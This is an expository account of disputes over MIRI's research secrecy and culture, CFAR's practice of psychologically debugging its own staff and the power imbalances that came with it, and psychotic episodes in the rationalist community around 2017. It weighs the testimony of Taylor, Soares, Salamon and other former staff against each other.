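Taylor's most striking example, in *Occupational Infohazards*, involves Soares. In her original account, he said that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available and someone just had to put them together. He wouldn't explain how, because that would be dangerous, and he encouraged her to work it out herself. She thought he was implying that MIRI knew of a workable design. Soares recalls that she was arguing that such AI would not come in their lifetimes, and that he said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing ideas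 were already in print. He denies thinking this was likely or expecting either of them to produce a working design. Taylor edited her post to say so, but she still thinks her reading was reasonable at the time.

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), written closer to the events, Soares said that there was "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI", and that he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. He wrote this more than a year after Taylor left, and he had been on the other side of the argument. It still suggests that MIRI had no single required view, though someone who disagreed with the director could have felt a lot of pressure. Soares's first reply did not mention the discouraged blog post, and Taylor didn't say who had discouraged it, so that claim depends on her account.

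### The plan to save the world

Taylor used Curzi's term "rarity narrative" for what people at MIRI believed about themselves. As she describes it, their task was to work out a complete formal theory of values, decisions and knowledge before the rest of the world built human-level AI. They believed their advantage was that they were "actually trying". She gradually came to feel that other people were not capable of solving the problem and that solving it was uniquely her job.

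She also wrote that Soares often talked about needing a plan to make the entire future go well. Her example was a plan to have a narrow AI design nanotechnology, use that to copy a human mind into a computer, and thereby let a small group take over the world. Soares agreed that he had talked about something like this. He called it his best concrete idea at the time but said he had never had much confidence in it, since the point of a concrete plan is to help people think. He also urged every team building advanced AI to make such plans. He said that by "we" he meant humanity, and he thought Taylor might have heard "MIRI". She replied that she had not meant that the plan was fixed or that the small group had to be MIRI, and added a note to the post.

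Taylor and Soares also differ in their memories of an argument about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Taylor had suggested persuading its researchers to care about making AI safe. She recalls Soares and Yudkowsky calling this naive and telling her it was reasonable for MIRI to develop early forms of the technology itself to compete. Soares says he meant that persuasion might take too long. He doesn't recall recommending competition, but does recall saying that MIRI would have better luck solving the problem first and persuading people afterwards.

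MIRI's own publications support a milder version of the rarity narrative. In the *2018 Update*, Soares described MIRI as a focal point of a rare moment in the history of science. He also quoted Salamon, by then a MIRI board member, as saying that humanity "sure seems kinda sunk" without much more of this kind of progress. But in the same post, Soares praised Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as a top researcher who was also working on the core of the problem. MIRI's leaders evidently thought their work was vital and that very few others were doing anything like it, but they didn't claim that nobody else could.

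Taylor does not object to such beliefs in general, and she holds one about her own work. People sometimes have to attempt hard things, she writes, and small groups such as the early quantum physicists have changed history. She worries about a group that claims to be special but shares too little for anyone to tell whether it is. She recommends comparing a supposed great thinker's public work with what one can learn elsewhere, and following the citations. Nobody outside MIRI could do that with its unpublished research.

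### Deference to Yudkowsky

Several people told Taylor that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Taylor herself considers him a philosopher of historic significance, though below Kant, Turing and Einstein, so a high opinion of him proves little by itself.

A remark by Salamon is better evidence. Michael Vassar, MIRI's former president, was criticising the thinking of various people, including leaders of both organisations. Taylor reports that Salamon said Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and that she thought this was bad because people who didn't agree on a leader would lose motivation. Years later, Salamon said she had worried about bias, because Vassar was prompting people to lower their opinion of Yudkowsky and never to raise it. Taylor included this explanation in her post but said it didn't match her impression at the time.

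In Taylor's account, Salamon wanted people to defer for the sake of coordination, whether or not the leader was right. Salamon says she was asking for a fairer assessment. The words Taylor quotes fit both accounts. Because Salamon was head of CFAR and did not manage MIRI's researchers, the remark is better evidence of the atmosphere than of any rule of employment.

### Fear of speaking

Taylor was afraid of what would happen if she criticised MIRI. She felt intense guilt about writing anything even slightly critical, and executives discouraged her from revealing things that might harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. When she mentioned the possibility of whistle-blowing, an acquaintance suggested she talk to Chelsea Manning, who went to prison for leaking US military secrets. At one point she imagined a MIRI executive assassinating her. She calls this a cognitive error and says she would have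 bet strongly against it even then, but that she did fear other responses. In the later exchange with Soares, she conceded that her idea of the dangers had been pretty wrong and had made her more afraid than she needed to be.

By her account in the October post, people argued with her, warned her and discouraged her, and she imagined much of the threat herself. She does not report that MIRI disciplined or dismissed her for disagreeing. Discouragement can keep someone quiet, but it is much milder than retaliation.

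Taylor complained that leaders tried to cut her off from Vassar, who was giving her a view from outside MIRI. In *Occupational Infohazards* she wrote that Soares disliked Vassar talking to "his" employees. Soares said he had been thinking of a different person, who was spending a lot of time in the office with one of the researchers. He said he had asked the researcher privately whether these conversations were welcome and let the matter drop when told they were. Taylor then noted that she had heard the story second-hand and no longer remembered from whom.

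Soares repeatedly confirmed that a conversation, or something like it, had taken place but disputed what he had meant. Taylor usually corrected the meaning but defended her original reading as fair. One reader of the exchange concluded that any summary she gave of another person's words probably misstated them, partly because she chose the remarks that had shocked her most. That is a harsh but sensible warning, because her testimony is stronger on what happened and how it felt than on what other people meant. Soares was also relying on memories about four years old, and he had an organisation's reputation to protect.

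### The policy of 2018

MIRI told donors in 2017 that it was starting new research directions alongside its older mathematical work. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Taylor had left 17 months earlier, so she worked only under the looser arrangements that preceded the published policy.

Under the policy, most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares explained the reasons at length in the *2018 Update*, which other staff helped to write. MIRI was pursuing what he called "deconfusion", work that lets people think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares thought everyone who tried to say exactly what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal needed deconfusion, like a ten-year-old wondering what infinity minus infinity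 is.

Soares explained the risk of publishing deconfusion research by comparing two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI would want to publish a discovery like that as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability. A new theory of how to aim an AI might similarly help people build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. Since nobody can easily tell in advance which kind of discovery they have, Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

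Soares also believed that the worry itself was slowing research down, because researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they discussed would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely. That is plausible, but the only evidence comes from the researchers themselves, who included Soares.

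He also gave reasons unrelated to danger. Writing for outsiders takes time, and MIRI's researchers found it distracting to imagine how their work would look to others. He compared early results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into a few equations. Many academics would sympathise with putting off papers for these reasons, but the reasons don't explain why colleagues shouldn't ask each other what they are doing. The policy was meant to let researchers share ideas more freely inside MIRI and leave the question of safety until somebody wanted to publish, whereas the rule that Taylor remembers from 2017 would have made sharing harder.

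Soares also listed the drawbacks of secrecy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere and give them less help. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also create social difficulties and extra administration. Soares expected to reduce the harm to recruitment and wasn't very worried about helping other researchers less, but he thought MIRI would probably face the rest in full. He also acknowledged that the few outsiders working on the same questions would suffer a real loss, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

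### What became of the research

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he announced that it had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments.

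MIRI had never kept all of its research secret. In 2020 it published a survey by Evan Hubinger of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, along with several pieces of theory, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents. But it warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. Most of its other research was also private by default.

MIRI continued to receive funding. Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year, more than four times what it spent in 2015. By then, the few outsiders qualified to judge MIRI's research had much less of it to look at.

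The project's failure doesn't show that the secrecy was a pretence. Ambitious research usually fails, and ideas that are no use for making AI safe could still help someone build it. MIRI's leaders also found the problem themselves, and they partly credited the pandemic, when many researchers lived and worked together in the countryside. MIRI reported that this had produced faster feedback and more willingness to change course, including the decision to give up on the 2017 research. So by its own assessment, a more insular way of living had helped it notice a mistake. Nobody can say whether outside critics would have noticed it sooner. Outsiders also can't do much to explain why the project failed, a question Soares left open, unless they can read the work.

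### Does the secrecy show manipulation?

Taylor argues most fully in *Occupational Infohazards* that MIRI asked a great deal of employees and donors on the basis of extraordinary claims about its importance. It withheld the information they needed to evaluate those claims, on the grounds that it was dangerous, and also withheld whatever they needed to check that it was dangerous. She wrote that this created "a black hole at the center of the organization", which took in money and effort but never provided a sufficient justification. In her view, MIRI's leaders were in effect asking people to submit to their personal authority.

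Much of this is right, and MIRI had conceded part of it in 2018 when it warned that donors would find its work harder to judge. But Taylor overstates the last step of the secrecy. MIRI published its general case for secrecy, and anyone can examine the comparison with probability theory without knowing any secrets. Outsiders could not check whether a particular result was hazardous. Donors also had MIRI's earlier published work, and some evidently thought that was enough.

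The argument is about structure, so it would hold even if everyone at MIRI were sincere, and there is decent evidence that they were. MIRI announced the policy publicly and listed its drawbacks. According to Soares, researchers had asked for closed projects themselves. When the research failed, he said so publicly. Someone running a confidence trick would have had little reason to do that, since secrecy would have made the failure easy to hide for years.

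A leader claiming knowledge that he knew he lacked would be better evidence of manipulation. Taylor comes close to alleging this when she says she was asked to pretend to have dangerous knowledge in order to join an inner circle. Her main example is the disputed conversation about the pieces of AI already being available, and Soares denies having meant any such thing. She also reports that Soares admitted in 2021 to having posted "political banalities" on MIRI's blog while she worked there. In 2017 she had complained to him about a misleading statement that used the word "excited", and he had insisted it wasn't a lie because the word could describe how strong a feeling was, not whether it was good. That is a worrying standard for an organisation whose supporters had to take so much on trust, though it is far less serious than inventing research results.

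Secrecy can do damage even when a group believes in good faith that its ideas are too dangerous to share, because the people most likely to find a flaw in those ideas never see them. Within the group, anyone who doubts the danger may look careless for saying so. The belief in the danger then survives whether or not it is true, because members have no way to tell.

MIRI could have reduced this risk. Taylor points out that mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries kept their methods secret and proved that they had them by winning public contests. She says MIRI's leaders did not use their private knowledge to win bets or arguments. They could also have shown the work to a few outside reviewers who promised to keep it secret, much as governments let some inspectors and legislators see classified programmes. The *2018 Update* mentioned sharing findings with trusted groups as a future option,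 but it left MIRI to choose what to share and with whom.

### A job applicant's view

People outside MIRI experienced its secrecy differently. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022) is a Russian programmer's account of applying for a software engineering job in February 2020. She did particularly well on the first test, according to the company that ran it, but MIRI rejected her the same day. The rejection came with a list of tasks, each about a week's work, that she could do to be reconsidered. She completed one and reminded MIRI that a US visa deadline was approaching, but the deadline passed without a reply. Two months later MIRI told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring. It said it would contact her when hiring resumed, but it never did.

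She noticed that MIRI had hired at least three other people in the meantime. She guessed that MIRI no longer needed programmers and was using the pandemic as an excuse. The first half is plausible. MIRI had wanted engineers in 2018 because of its new research directions, and by December 2020 it was giving those up as its main effort. An applicant could not have known that in the spring. MIRI's managers may not have known yet either, so this doesn't show that anyone lied to her.

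Other people in the discussion blamed disorganisation. A former MIRI employee who had handled some enquiries recalled a system for tracking tasks, but no check on whether applicants were being missed. Many people whom staff weren't sure how to evaluate waited a long time or never heard back, and nobody made it a priority to keep the public pages up to date. Several commenters noted that large technology companies also leave applicants without a reply. Disorganisation probably best explains what happened to her, without assuming any deceit.

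Her post is more useful for showing how little an outsider could find out. She could see hardly any of MIRI's research, and its website was often out of date. Her evidence about the atmosphere at work consisted of two positive reviews on an employer-rating site, a blogger's assurance about the researchers' character, another applicant's account of an awkward interview, and Taylor's fear of assassination. She recognised that unhappy people might be more likely to write about their experiences, and asked others to share theirs. Because so little was published, a single alarming account counted for a lot, which was bad for both MIRI and applicants.

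She also criticised "metahonesty", a norm Yudkowsky had proposed. Someone who follows it may lie in extreme circumstances but should tell the truth about when they would lie, so anyone with doubts can ask. The applicant thought this would fail wherever one side had more power, because an employee is unlikely to question a boss's honesty to his face. Commenters didn't see how this related to her application, but it bears on Taylor's case. Soares had told Taylor she could always ask about his rules on honesty and whether he was speaking for himself or for MIRI. Taylor later said even ordinary clarifying questions had felt hard to ask at the time.

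### How open MIRI has become

In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI did not make it a priority to explain itself and that its work was not outreach. MIRI has since reversed much of that by turning to policy and public outreach, which depend on explaining things to outsiders. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI repeated that the 2017 research push had largely failed and said that it should simply drop old beliefs and strategies that turned out to be wrong.

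Individual researchers also speak more freely. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a researcher who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 answered questions on LessWrong, and began by naming the other members of his team. By Taylor's account, a researcher could not have asked a colleague for that information in 2017. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a sceptical reader asked why anyone should donate, and an employee replied with a personal assessment of MIRI's record. The employee thought the older mathematical research and a recent book had been clear successes. The employee also thought that a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

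## CFAR: psychological debugging and power among staff

CFAR aimed to help people examine their own minds, and its staff practised on each other. Taylor's October 2021 post criticised both CFAR and MIRI, and at least seven current and former CFAR employees joined the discussion in the comments, including Anna Salamon, who had been one of CFAR's leaders since it began. They argued about who had debugged whom, how often, and whether people could refuse.

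### What the workshops taught

*The tech elite's favorite pop intellectual* (Wallace, 2021) names CFAR's founders as Julia Galef, Salamon, the research scientist Andrew Critch and the maths and science educator Michael Smith. The writer Max Read quotes CFAR's description of its workshops, which offered training in "forming accurate beliefs, navigating intellectual disagreement" and making better use of one's "internal advisors".

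One standard class taught goal factoring. A participant takes a plan, such as applying to medical school, and lists what they hope to get out of it, perhaps a secure income, their parents' approval and a chance to help people. They then brainstorm other ways to get each one separately. Finally they go back to the whole list and make a new plan, which may still be medical school. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its main workshops for about two of those years, described the method this way and said there was hardly anything psychological about it.

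Another technique, double crux, is for two people who disagree. Each looks for a belief that would change their mind on the main question if it turned out to be false. If two parents disagree about banning phones at school, and both would switch sides depending on whether phones lower exam results, they can look for studies. In an internal version, someone treats two conflicting parts of their own mind as the people who disagree. Salamon led many people through the internal version on the subject of human extinction, and said they often reacted strongly as it sank in that "we might all die".

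Participants also debugged each other in pairs, and some CFAR programmes used circling, a group conversation in which people say aloud what they notice about themselves and each other. According to Salamon, circling is meant to make the subtext of a conversation explicit. She and Sabien both said that it often leaves people emotionally exposed, though neither thought this was the aim.

Taylor thought most of CFAR's techniques were fine and had learned a lot from studying her own mind. CFAR also knew that the techniques could go wrong. One employee wrote that the training for workshop mentors included extensive advice on avoiding psychological harm, because such harm sometimes happened. The dispute is mainly about what happened when staff used these methods on their colleagues.

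### Debugging a colleague

In an invented example, Dana works for a small non-profit and tells her manager that the next workshop is too soon. The manager asks what she feels when she imagines running it. Dana notices a tightness in her chest, and a few questions later she remembers forgetting her lines in a school play while her father watched. After half an hour they agree that she is afraid of failing in public. Dana feels relieved, thanks her manager and drops the objection, although they never discussed the date.

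The manager may be kind and may be right about Dana's fear, but the workshop may still be too soon. A manager who treats her objection as a symptom doesn't have to answer it, and if she raises it again she will only seem more frightened. The manager has also learned something private about her and will still know it when choosing who leads the next event.

Therapy has some of the same imbalance. Taylor points out in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that a therapist can tell a client that they are being defensive but wouldn't accept the same remark in return. But people normally get therapy from strangers. Professional codes discourage therapists from treating their own employees and require them to keep what they hear confidential, and a client can leave without losing a salary. Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, said the debugger was there to assist the other person,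 rather like a midwife, not to do something to them. He admitted that the role could still carry a lot of power when one of the two already had higher status.

### The complaints

Taylor wrote that people around MIRI and CFAR debugged those they had power over, as at Leverage, and that Salamon did a lot of it. She quoted the blogger Ben Hoffman's remark that "every conversation with Anna turns into an Anna-debugging-you conversation", which she and others recognised. The remark is plainly an exaggeration, and it doesn't show much about how Salamon managed employees, since Taylor worked for MIRI and knew her socially. Taylor's more worrying claim, which she had heard second-hand, is that CFAR's staff mixed debugging with discussions of internal conflicts, some of which could end with a person leaving. If so, someone could be confiding their fears to a colleague who was also helping to decide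 whether they stayed.

The longest list of complaints came from an anonymous commenter called PhoenixFriend, who claimed to be a current or former CFAR employee using a pseudonym to avoid retribution. PhoenixFriend believed that CFAR had become much more cult-like than Taylor or her readers realised. They later deleted the comment, but the replies quote most of it. Salamon wrote that she was fairly sure she knew who PhoenixFriend was but would not name them publicly. She accepted that they were describing their experience sincerely, so PhoenixFriend was probably an insider.

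Sabien and Salamon both went through the list at length, and their answers differ in useful ways.

| PhoenixFriend's complaint | Sabien | Salamon |
|---|---|---|
| Junior staff could hardly avoid debugging by leaders, who could avoid it themselves | More extreme than anything he saw, but not absurd | At least three people had a lot of it "sort of forced" on them; many others did not |
| Staff had to attend circling sessions with their superiors | Close to his experience | Thought Sabien's account was probably more accurate than hers |
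| Leaders could decline to double crux, while juniors who declined seemed dishonest | Believable, but no worse than how most people behave | Probably true and important, but no worse than most organisations |
| Staff felt pressure to defer to Salamon's judgement | Did not feel it; saw her try hard to stop people deferring | It happened, and she probably helped cause it |
| Staff grew apart from family and friends and looked down on outsiders | The opposite of his experience | Not her experience at all |
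| Leaders cast colleagues as characters in fairy tales or myths in order to blame them | Read to him as outright false | Mostly or almost entirely false, apart from one extreme conversation and some repeated conflicts |
| Nobody knew whether work rules or party rules applied at social events | Did not notice it, but found it credible | No specific answer |

The complaint about circling has the best support. Sabien recalled that the staff had built up enough trust to discuss very intimate subjects safely. Then several new people joined without any introduction, and everyone was expected to stay just as open. He objected openly and boycotted the sessions for several months, but even though he was a senior employee, he was eventually told that he had to come back because it was part of the job.

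PhoenixFriend also claimed that CFAR's leaders commonly used psychedelic drugs and that other staff imitated them. Sabien, Tyre and an employee who worked there from 2014 to 2016 all denied seeing anything like this. Tyre remembered two kinds of conversation about psychedelics at work: instructions not to discuss them with participants, and warnings from Salamon that they were destabilising. Sabien knew of one colleague who had spoken quietly, outside work, about taking them. These denials don't rule out private use, but they count heavily against the claim that leaders used psychedelics openly enough for staff to imitate them.

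PhoenixFriend said that Connection Theory, the psychological theory behind Leverage's charting, had largely inspired goal factoring. Salamon replied that she had taught an early version in 2012, before Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, taught anything at CFAR. But she confirmed that Anders then developed the class and taught it at many workshops, and she thought this was partly because it resembled the first step of his own method. Sabien originally wrote that goal factoring bore no resemblance to charting and later edited this to "little resemblance". CFAR and Leverage evidently exchanged ideas, though goal factoring leaves out charting's search for hidden beliefs.

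### Why colleagues saw such different things

Tyre called several of PhoenixFriend's points flatly false and said that many others badly distorted something real. He thought the phrase "rank and file" was misleading to the point of dishonesty. CFAR had never had more than 10 or 11 people, he wrote, and someone who led a colleague at one workshop might take orders from that colleague at the next. He said that he could easily avoid having Salamon debug him and that she had always respected his limits. He estimated that about once every four months they had a deep conversation or one in which she taught him a mental technique, usually at his request. Sometimes he debugged her. Another colleague said that Salamon debugged him about three times for every two times he debugged her.

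Sabien recalled fewer than five debugging sessions with less senior staff in three years, none of which he had pushed for. He repeatedly cautioned that PhoenixFriend might have worked there at a different time or in a different part of the group, and that his own position was fairly secure.

Another former employee thought that people at CFAR partly created the conditions they expected to find, an explanation that fits most of this testimony. CFAR described itself as flat, but this employee felt there was a definite social hierarchy among its dozen or so people. They admired Sabien and Tyre for treating everyone as equals, and thought this was partly why the two were treated as equals in return. The employee had felt like a victim whom nobody cared about, and said that people with that outlook tended to end up at the bottom. Even so, they did not consider CFAR a cult or think it was comparably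 bad to Leverage.

Tyre's argument from size is therefore weaker than it looks. In a group of 11, everyone can know whose opinion matters without an organisation chart, and Tyre agreed that staff respected Salamon greatly and often deferred to her. He said that early on he had been too willing to defer to her himself, and might have changed the direction of his life at her suggestion without really seeing why. He didn't think this had done him much harm, and said that young people are often like this with someone they admire.

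Sabien had personal reasons to doubt that he would have noticed everything. He had come to believe that Brent Dill, a community member later accused of abuse, had behaved unusually well around him, so that his good opinion protected Dill. He didn't suggest that anyone at CFAR had done the same, but colleagues who can comfortably object are the least likely to see what happens to those who can't.

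Someone who had been a guest instructor and was heavily involved around 2014 and 2015 said that what they had seen or heard at the time confirmed several of PhoenixFriend's complaints, and that none of the complaints seemed out of place. They had seen, or at least heard of, Salamon appearing to give people authority over something and then stepping in when they didn't do what she expected. When others asked for specifics, they couldn't remember many. The employee from 2014 to 2016 suggested that some of the complaints came from an exceptionally bad working relationship between Salamon and one colleague, which an observer might have mistaken for how the whole organisation worked.

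### What Salamon conceded and denied

Salamon first responded to Taylor's post by writing that it spoke for her. Several colleagues were dismayed because they thought readers would take this to mean that CFAR had been as bad as Leverage. She also showed a colleague a draft of her reply to PhoenixFriend. The colleague told her it was too agreeable and would unfairly damage other people's reputations, and she added more disagreement before publishing it. She kept the remaining admissions despite pressure to make fewer, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

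She denied PhoenixFriend's claim that she had described her method as "implanting an engine of desperation" in people. She had talked about "quiet desperation", a phrase adapted from Thoreau, but meant getting in touch with desperation that was already there. Tyre also remembered the interest in quiet desperation, but had never heard of an "engine of desperation". She did not accept that forced debugging was widespread, and said that she had always chosen when to get help from colleagues and what to discuss.

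But Salamon accepted that what happened to the three people was "clearly not okay in hindsight". They had not complained clearly, and the sessions were an expected part of their jobs or their regular meetings with her or others. She called this predictably harmful, in ways that therapists' ethical guidelines had long recognised, and said she regretted it. When a colleague wrote that only about three people had been affected, and much less badly than Curzi at Leverage, Salamon answered that this understated the number and the seriousness. She could think of "real scarring" outside the three cases. One early, peripheral staff member had left in a mental health crisis that she thought was plausibly connected with debugging and trial periods. She wrote that stress at work had definitely contributed, as had a condition that CFAR didn't know about.

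She said the worst of it came in the early years, when CFAR was less professional and revolved more around her, and that Pete Michaud's appointment as executive director had helped a good deal. This could explain why Sabien, who arrived in 2015, and Tyre, who arrived in 2016, saw so little. It doesn't explain everything, because Sabien associated the most intense circling and one-to-one conversations with the periods during his own time at CFAR when power was least equal.

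Salamon also explained how she had got people to defer to her. She withheld her opinion and listened to the other person's view, then presented evidence against some of their assumptions. When they came up with a new view, she did it again. She never showed her own reasoning, so they had nothing to argue against. Eventually they gave up and deferred, and she wrote that on some level this was what she wanted.

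In another comment she wrote that she had been "manipulating the staff of CFAR by giving them narratives" about how doing what she wanted would help save the world. She told different people different stories, watched how they reacted and adjusted the next one. She also withheld information so that others couldn't affect CFAR's plans in ways she couldn't predict. She said that she had not told anyone anything she believed to be false, and that neither she nor the others were fully conscious of most of this. Some, she said, had gone along because it was easier or because it made them feel important.

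This is the most direct admission of manipulation by a leader of either organisation, and it concerns her own motives, which an outsider could hardly have proved. But she was judging CFAR against what a sincere 12-year-old reader of the Sequences might hope for from adults trying to save the world. She thought independent observers would place CFAR in the less corrupt half of non-profits of its size and age, and at a board member's request she added that nobody had embezzled anything. Plenty of managers give each employee whichever version of a plan will motivate them, but this was worse at CFAR because the people she was steering had come to learn how to think for themselves, and some had let her examine their private fears. Her account shows a leader controlling people for a cause she believed in, partly from habit, but it doesn't show that she set out to hurt or exploit them.

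### The comparison with Leverage

Most CFAR employees who compared the two organisations thought Leverage had been far worse. Tyre estimated that Leverage had at least ten times as many hours of superiors debugging subordinates, and said it took up much of a person's day there. He had first called Leverage "an order of magnitude worse" overall, but withdrew the phrase because it sounded more precise than it was. Another colleague said that, unlike Leverage's founder, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR had to his knowledge never slept with subordinates. CFAR also did not make departing staff promise not to criticise it. Salamon agreed about the relationships and said CFAR had tried less than most organisations to control what its staff said about it. Sabien, who had left on cool terms, said nobody had ever asked him to sign such an agreement or implied that he shouldn't speak.

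Salamon thought a typical American who watched both CFAR and Leverage would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019. She guessed that CFAR in its early years did about a tenth as much harm of this kind per employee as the worst parts of Leverage, and she called that "a lot". She also thought average workplaces did more than a tenth as much damage to people's basic abilities as Leverage had done. A commenter reasonably objected that she had spent ten years mostly among people connected with CFAR and had offered little evidence about anywhere else.

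These numbers are impressions. Salamon offered to supply the email addresses of past and present staff to anyone trustworthy who wanted to run an anonymous survey. A survey would show how common forced debugging was much better than counting the people who happened to comment.

### Did the techniques work?

For a longitudinal study in 2015, CFAR surveyed 135 people before they attended a workshop and again about a year later. On average they reported modest improvements in areas such as life satisfaction and conscientiousness. The study had no control group, and some participants would have improved anyway, since people often sign up for a workshop when they want their lives to change. Participants also rated themselves, and those who had a bad time may have been less inclined to fill in the second questionnaire. The study is therefore weak evidence that the workshops helped people, though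 it is decent evidence that they did not leave most participants worse off.

Brennan reports that CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept those that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. An hour with an outside volunteer is much safer than Leverage's all-day sessions among housemates. Brennan also found that CFAR had occasionally failed to keep curriculum development, management and therapy separate, which is consistent with Salamon's account. A technique could pass the test with volunteers and still do harm when a manager used it on staff, and neither the survey nor the volunteer sessions would have detected that harm.

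CFAR also did less research over time. The employee from 2014 to 2016 said that CFAR had done much more testing outside workshops before they arrived. Staff expected to resume it once they could organise events more efficiently, but they used the time they saved to run more events. PhoenixFriend complained that CFAR had come to idolise its old techniques and had not developed new ones in years. Sabien agreed entirely. He thought it "really really bad" that, as far as he knew, CFAR had published no substantially new material in his last year or in the three years after he left. Nobody had opposed new work, but it wasn't a priority.

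### The turn to AI risk

In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on improving people's thinking for the sake of AI safety. Teaching and recruitment became harder to separate after that. PhoenixFriend alleged that when Salamon came to expect advanced AI soon, a "herd" of employees and volunteers adopted her view almost overnight, and that she put substantial pressure on the team to act accordingly. Sabien could neither confirm nor deny this. Another commenter guessed that about 60% of CFAR's work was finding staff for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was, partly because MIRI had given up the research it had been hiring for.

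The new focus extended the problem of power beyond CFAR's own employees. Some people attended its workshops for programmers in the hope of getting a job, and those workshops included circling. Salamon later considered this a mistake, because she thought "something pretty powerfully bad" could happen when people opened up their inner lives while also trying to please somebody who was judging them. She still believed that circling had brought huge benefits at those workshops, and that well-led circling was probably fine at events with less emphasis on recruitment.

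In *Comment reply* (2022), Salamon tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than people might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems like AI risk. Her main guess was that CFAR had met much the same obstacles as earlier self-help and human potential movements. For example, it is hard to tell which exercises work, and in many areas of life people gain more by influencing others than by thinking clearly. Her own account of managing CFAR is an example of the second obstacle, because it describes getting results by controlling the story.

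A former employee replied that readers might wrongly conclude that a better-run CFAR would have succeeded. In their view, the goal was extremely ambitious, there may have been few suitable people to find, and the training might take ten years to show results, in which case CFAR could not have learned much from its mistakes in time. They also partly blamed CFAR's own cowardice. Both explanations may be right. Slow and unclear results would have left the staff with little except Salamon's judgement for assessing their progress.

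### Taking stock and starting again

CFAR's staff held a reunion in 2021, shortly before the argument over Taylor's post. One former employee had thought Salamon avoidant, afraid and too controlling, but came away thinking that she was asking for feedback and had recommitted herself to honesty. Sabien had declined his invitation, unable to convince himself that he would be safe or welcome there. He later suspected that this had been a mistake.

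There was also a weekend post-mortem on CFAR, but apparently nobody published its conclusions. A critic who had once been a guest instructor said an attendee had told him he wasn't invited because he was "not a STEM person", although he had a master's degree in mathematics and statistics. Another attendee guessed that the organisers had wanted people who had worked at CFAR. The critic replied that he knew of several attendees who had never worked there. He gave CFAR no credit for discussions that led to no improvement visible from outside, and the attendee thought that was fair. The private meeting may well have helped the people who were there, but former employees who didn't attend and people considering a workshop learned nothing from it.

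CFAR resumed its main workshops in 2025, with Salamon still closely involved. It also started calling itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality instead of "the", a small step away from the belief that it was the only place doing such work.

Salamon described the most relevant safeguards for staff in 2021. She said she intended to avoid extensively debugging anyone she had direct power over. CFAR had by then adopted a form of holacracy, a system that divides authority among roles instead of giving it to managers, and she thought this left few imbalances of power to abuse. She had also started letting colleagues see her opinions and the reasons for them, which makes it easier to disagree with her. One commenter proposed also having an outside psychologist, preferably not a rationalist, talk to employees regularly. An outsider would help with a problem Salamon herself raised. She wrote that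 people in power easily underestimate how bad it is to have none, and that she had not done much to correct for this.

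## The psychotic episodes around 2017 and the dispute over their cause

Around 2017, several people in or near the community became psychotic. One of them, the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, thinks conditions at MIRI contributed heavily to her episode. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog *Slate Star Codex* was popular among rationalists, blamed the influence of Michael Vassar, MIRI's former president. Vassar disputes this. Zack Davis, who had been psychotic himself and knew Vassar well, thought Vassar tended to seek out people who were already at risk.

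### Who had an episode

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor wrote that at least three people besides herself in the two organisations' immediate social circle had gone into psychiatric institutions. She also described a man who became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, took the worker's car and went to jail. Others then reported further episodes, including their own.

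| Who | Link to MIRI or CFAR | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, October 2017 | Worked at MIRI from 2015 to June 2017 | Taylor |
| At least three people who went into psychiatric institutions | At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had done shorter work with it; otherwise only the social circle | Taylor, October 2021 |
| The man who went to jail | Never an employee; attended several CFAR events, including a fairly exclusive one about AI | Taylor, and later the man himself |
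| Davis, February 2017 | Same social circle | Davis |
| At least two people with little contact with Vassar | Former MIRI employees | Taylor, December 2021 |
| At least four people who had not listened to Vassar's views on society | Had worked "in some capacity" with CFAR or MIRI | PhoenixFriend |

Adding up the rows would probably count some people twice. Davis, for instance, thought his episode was likely one that people were already talking about.

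The last row is the most doubtful. PhoenixFriend, CFAR's anonymous critic, gave no names, and Eli Tyre, formerly of CFAR, didn't know whom PhoenixFriend meant. To his knowledge, nobody on CFAR's staff had had a psychotic episode while working there or afterwards. Both could be right, because PhoenixFriend's wording also covers volunteers and MIRI's employees, and Tyre was speaking only of CFAR's staff. If Taylor and PhoenixFriend had the same people in mind, Taylor's two former MIRI employees would be two of the four.

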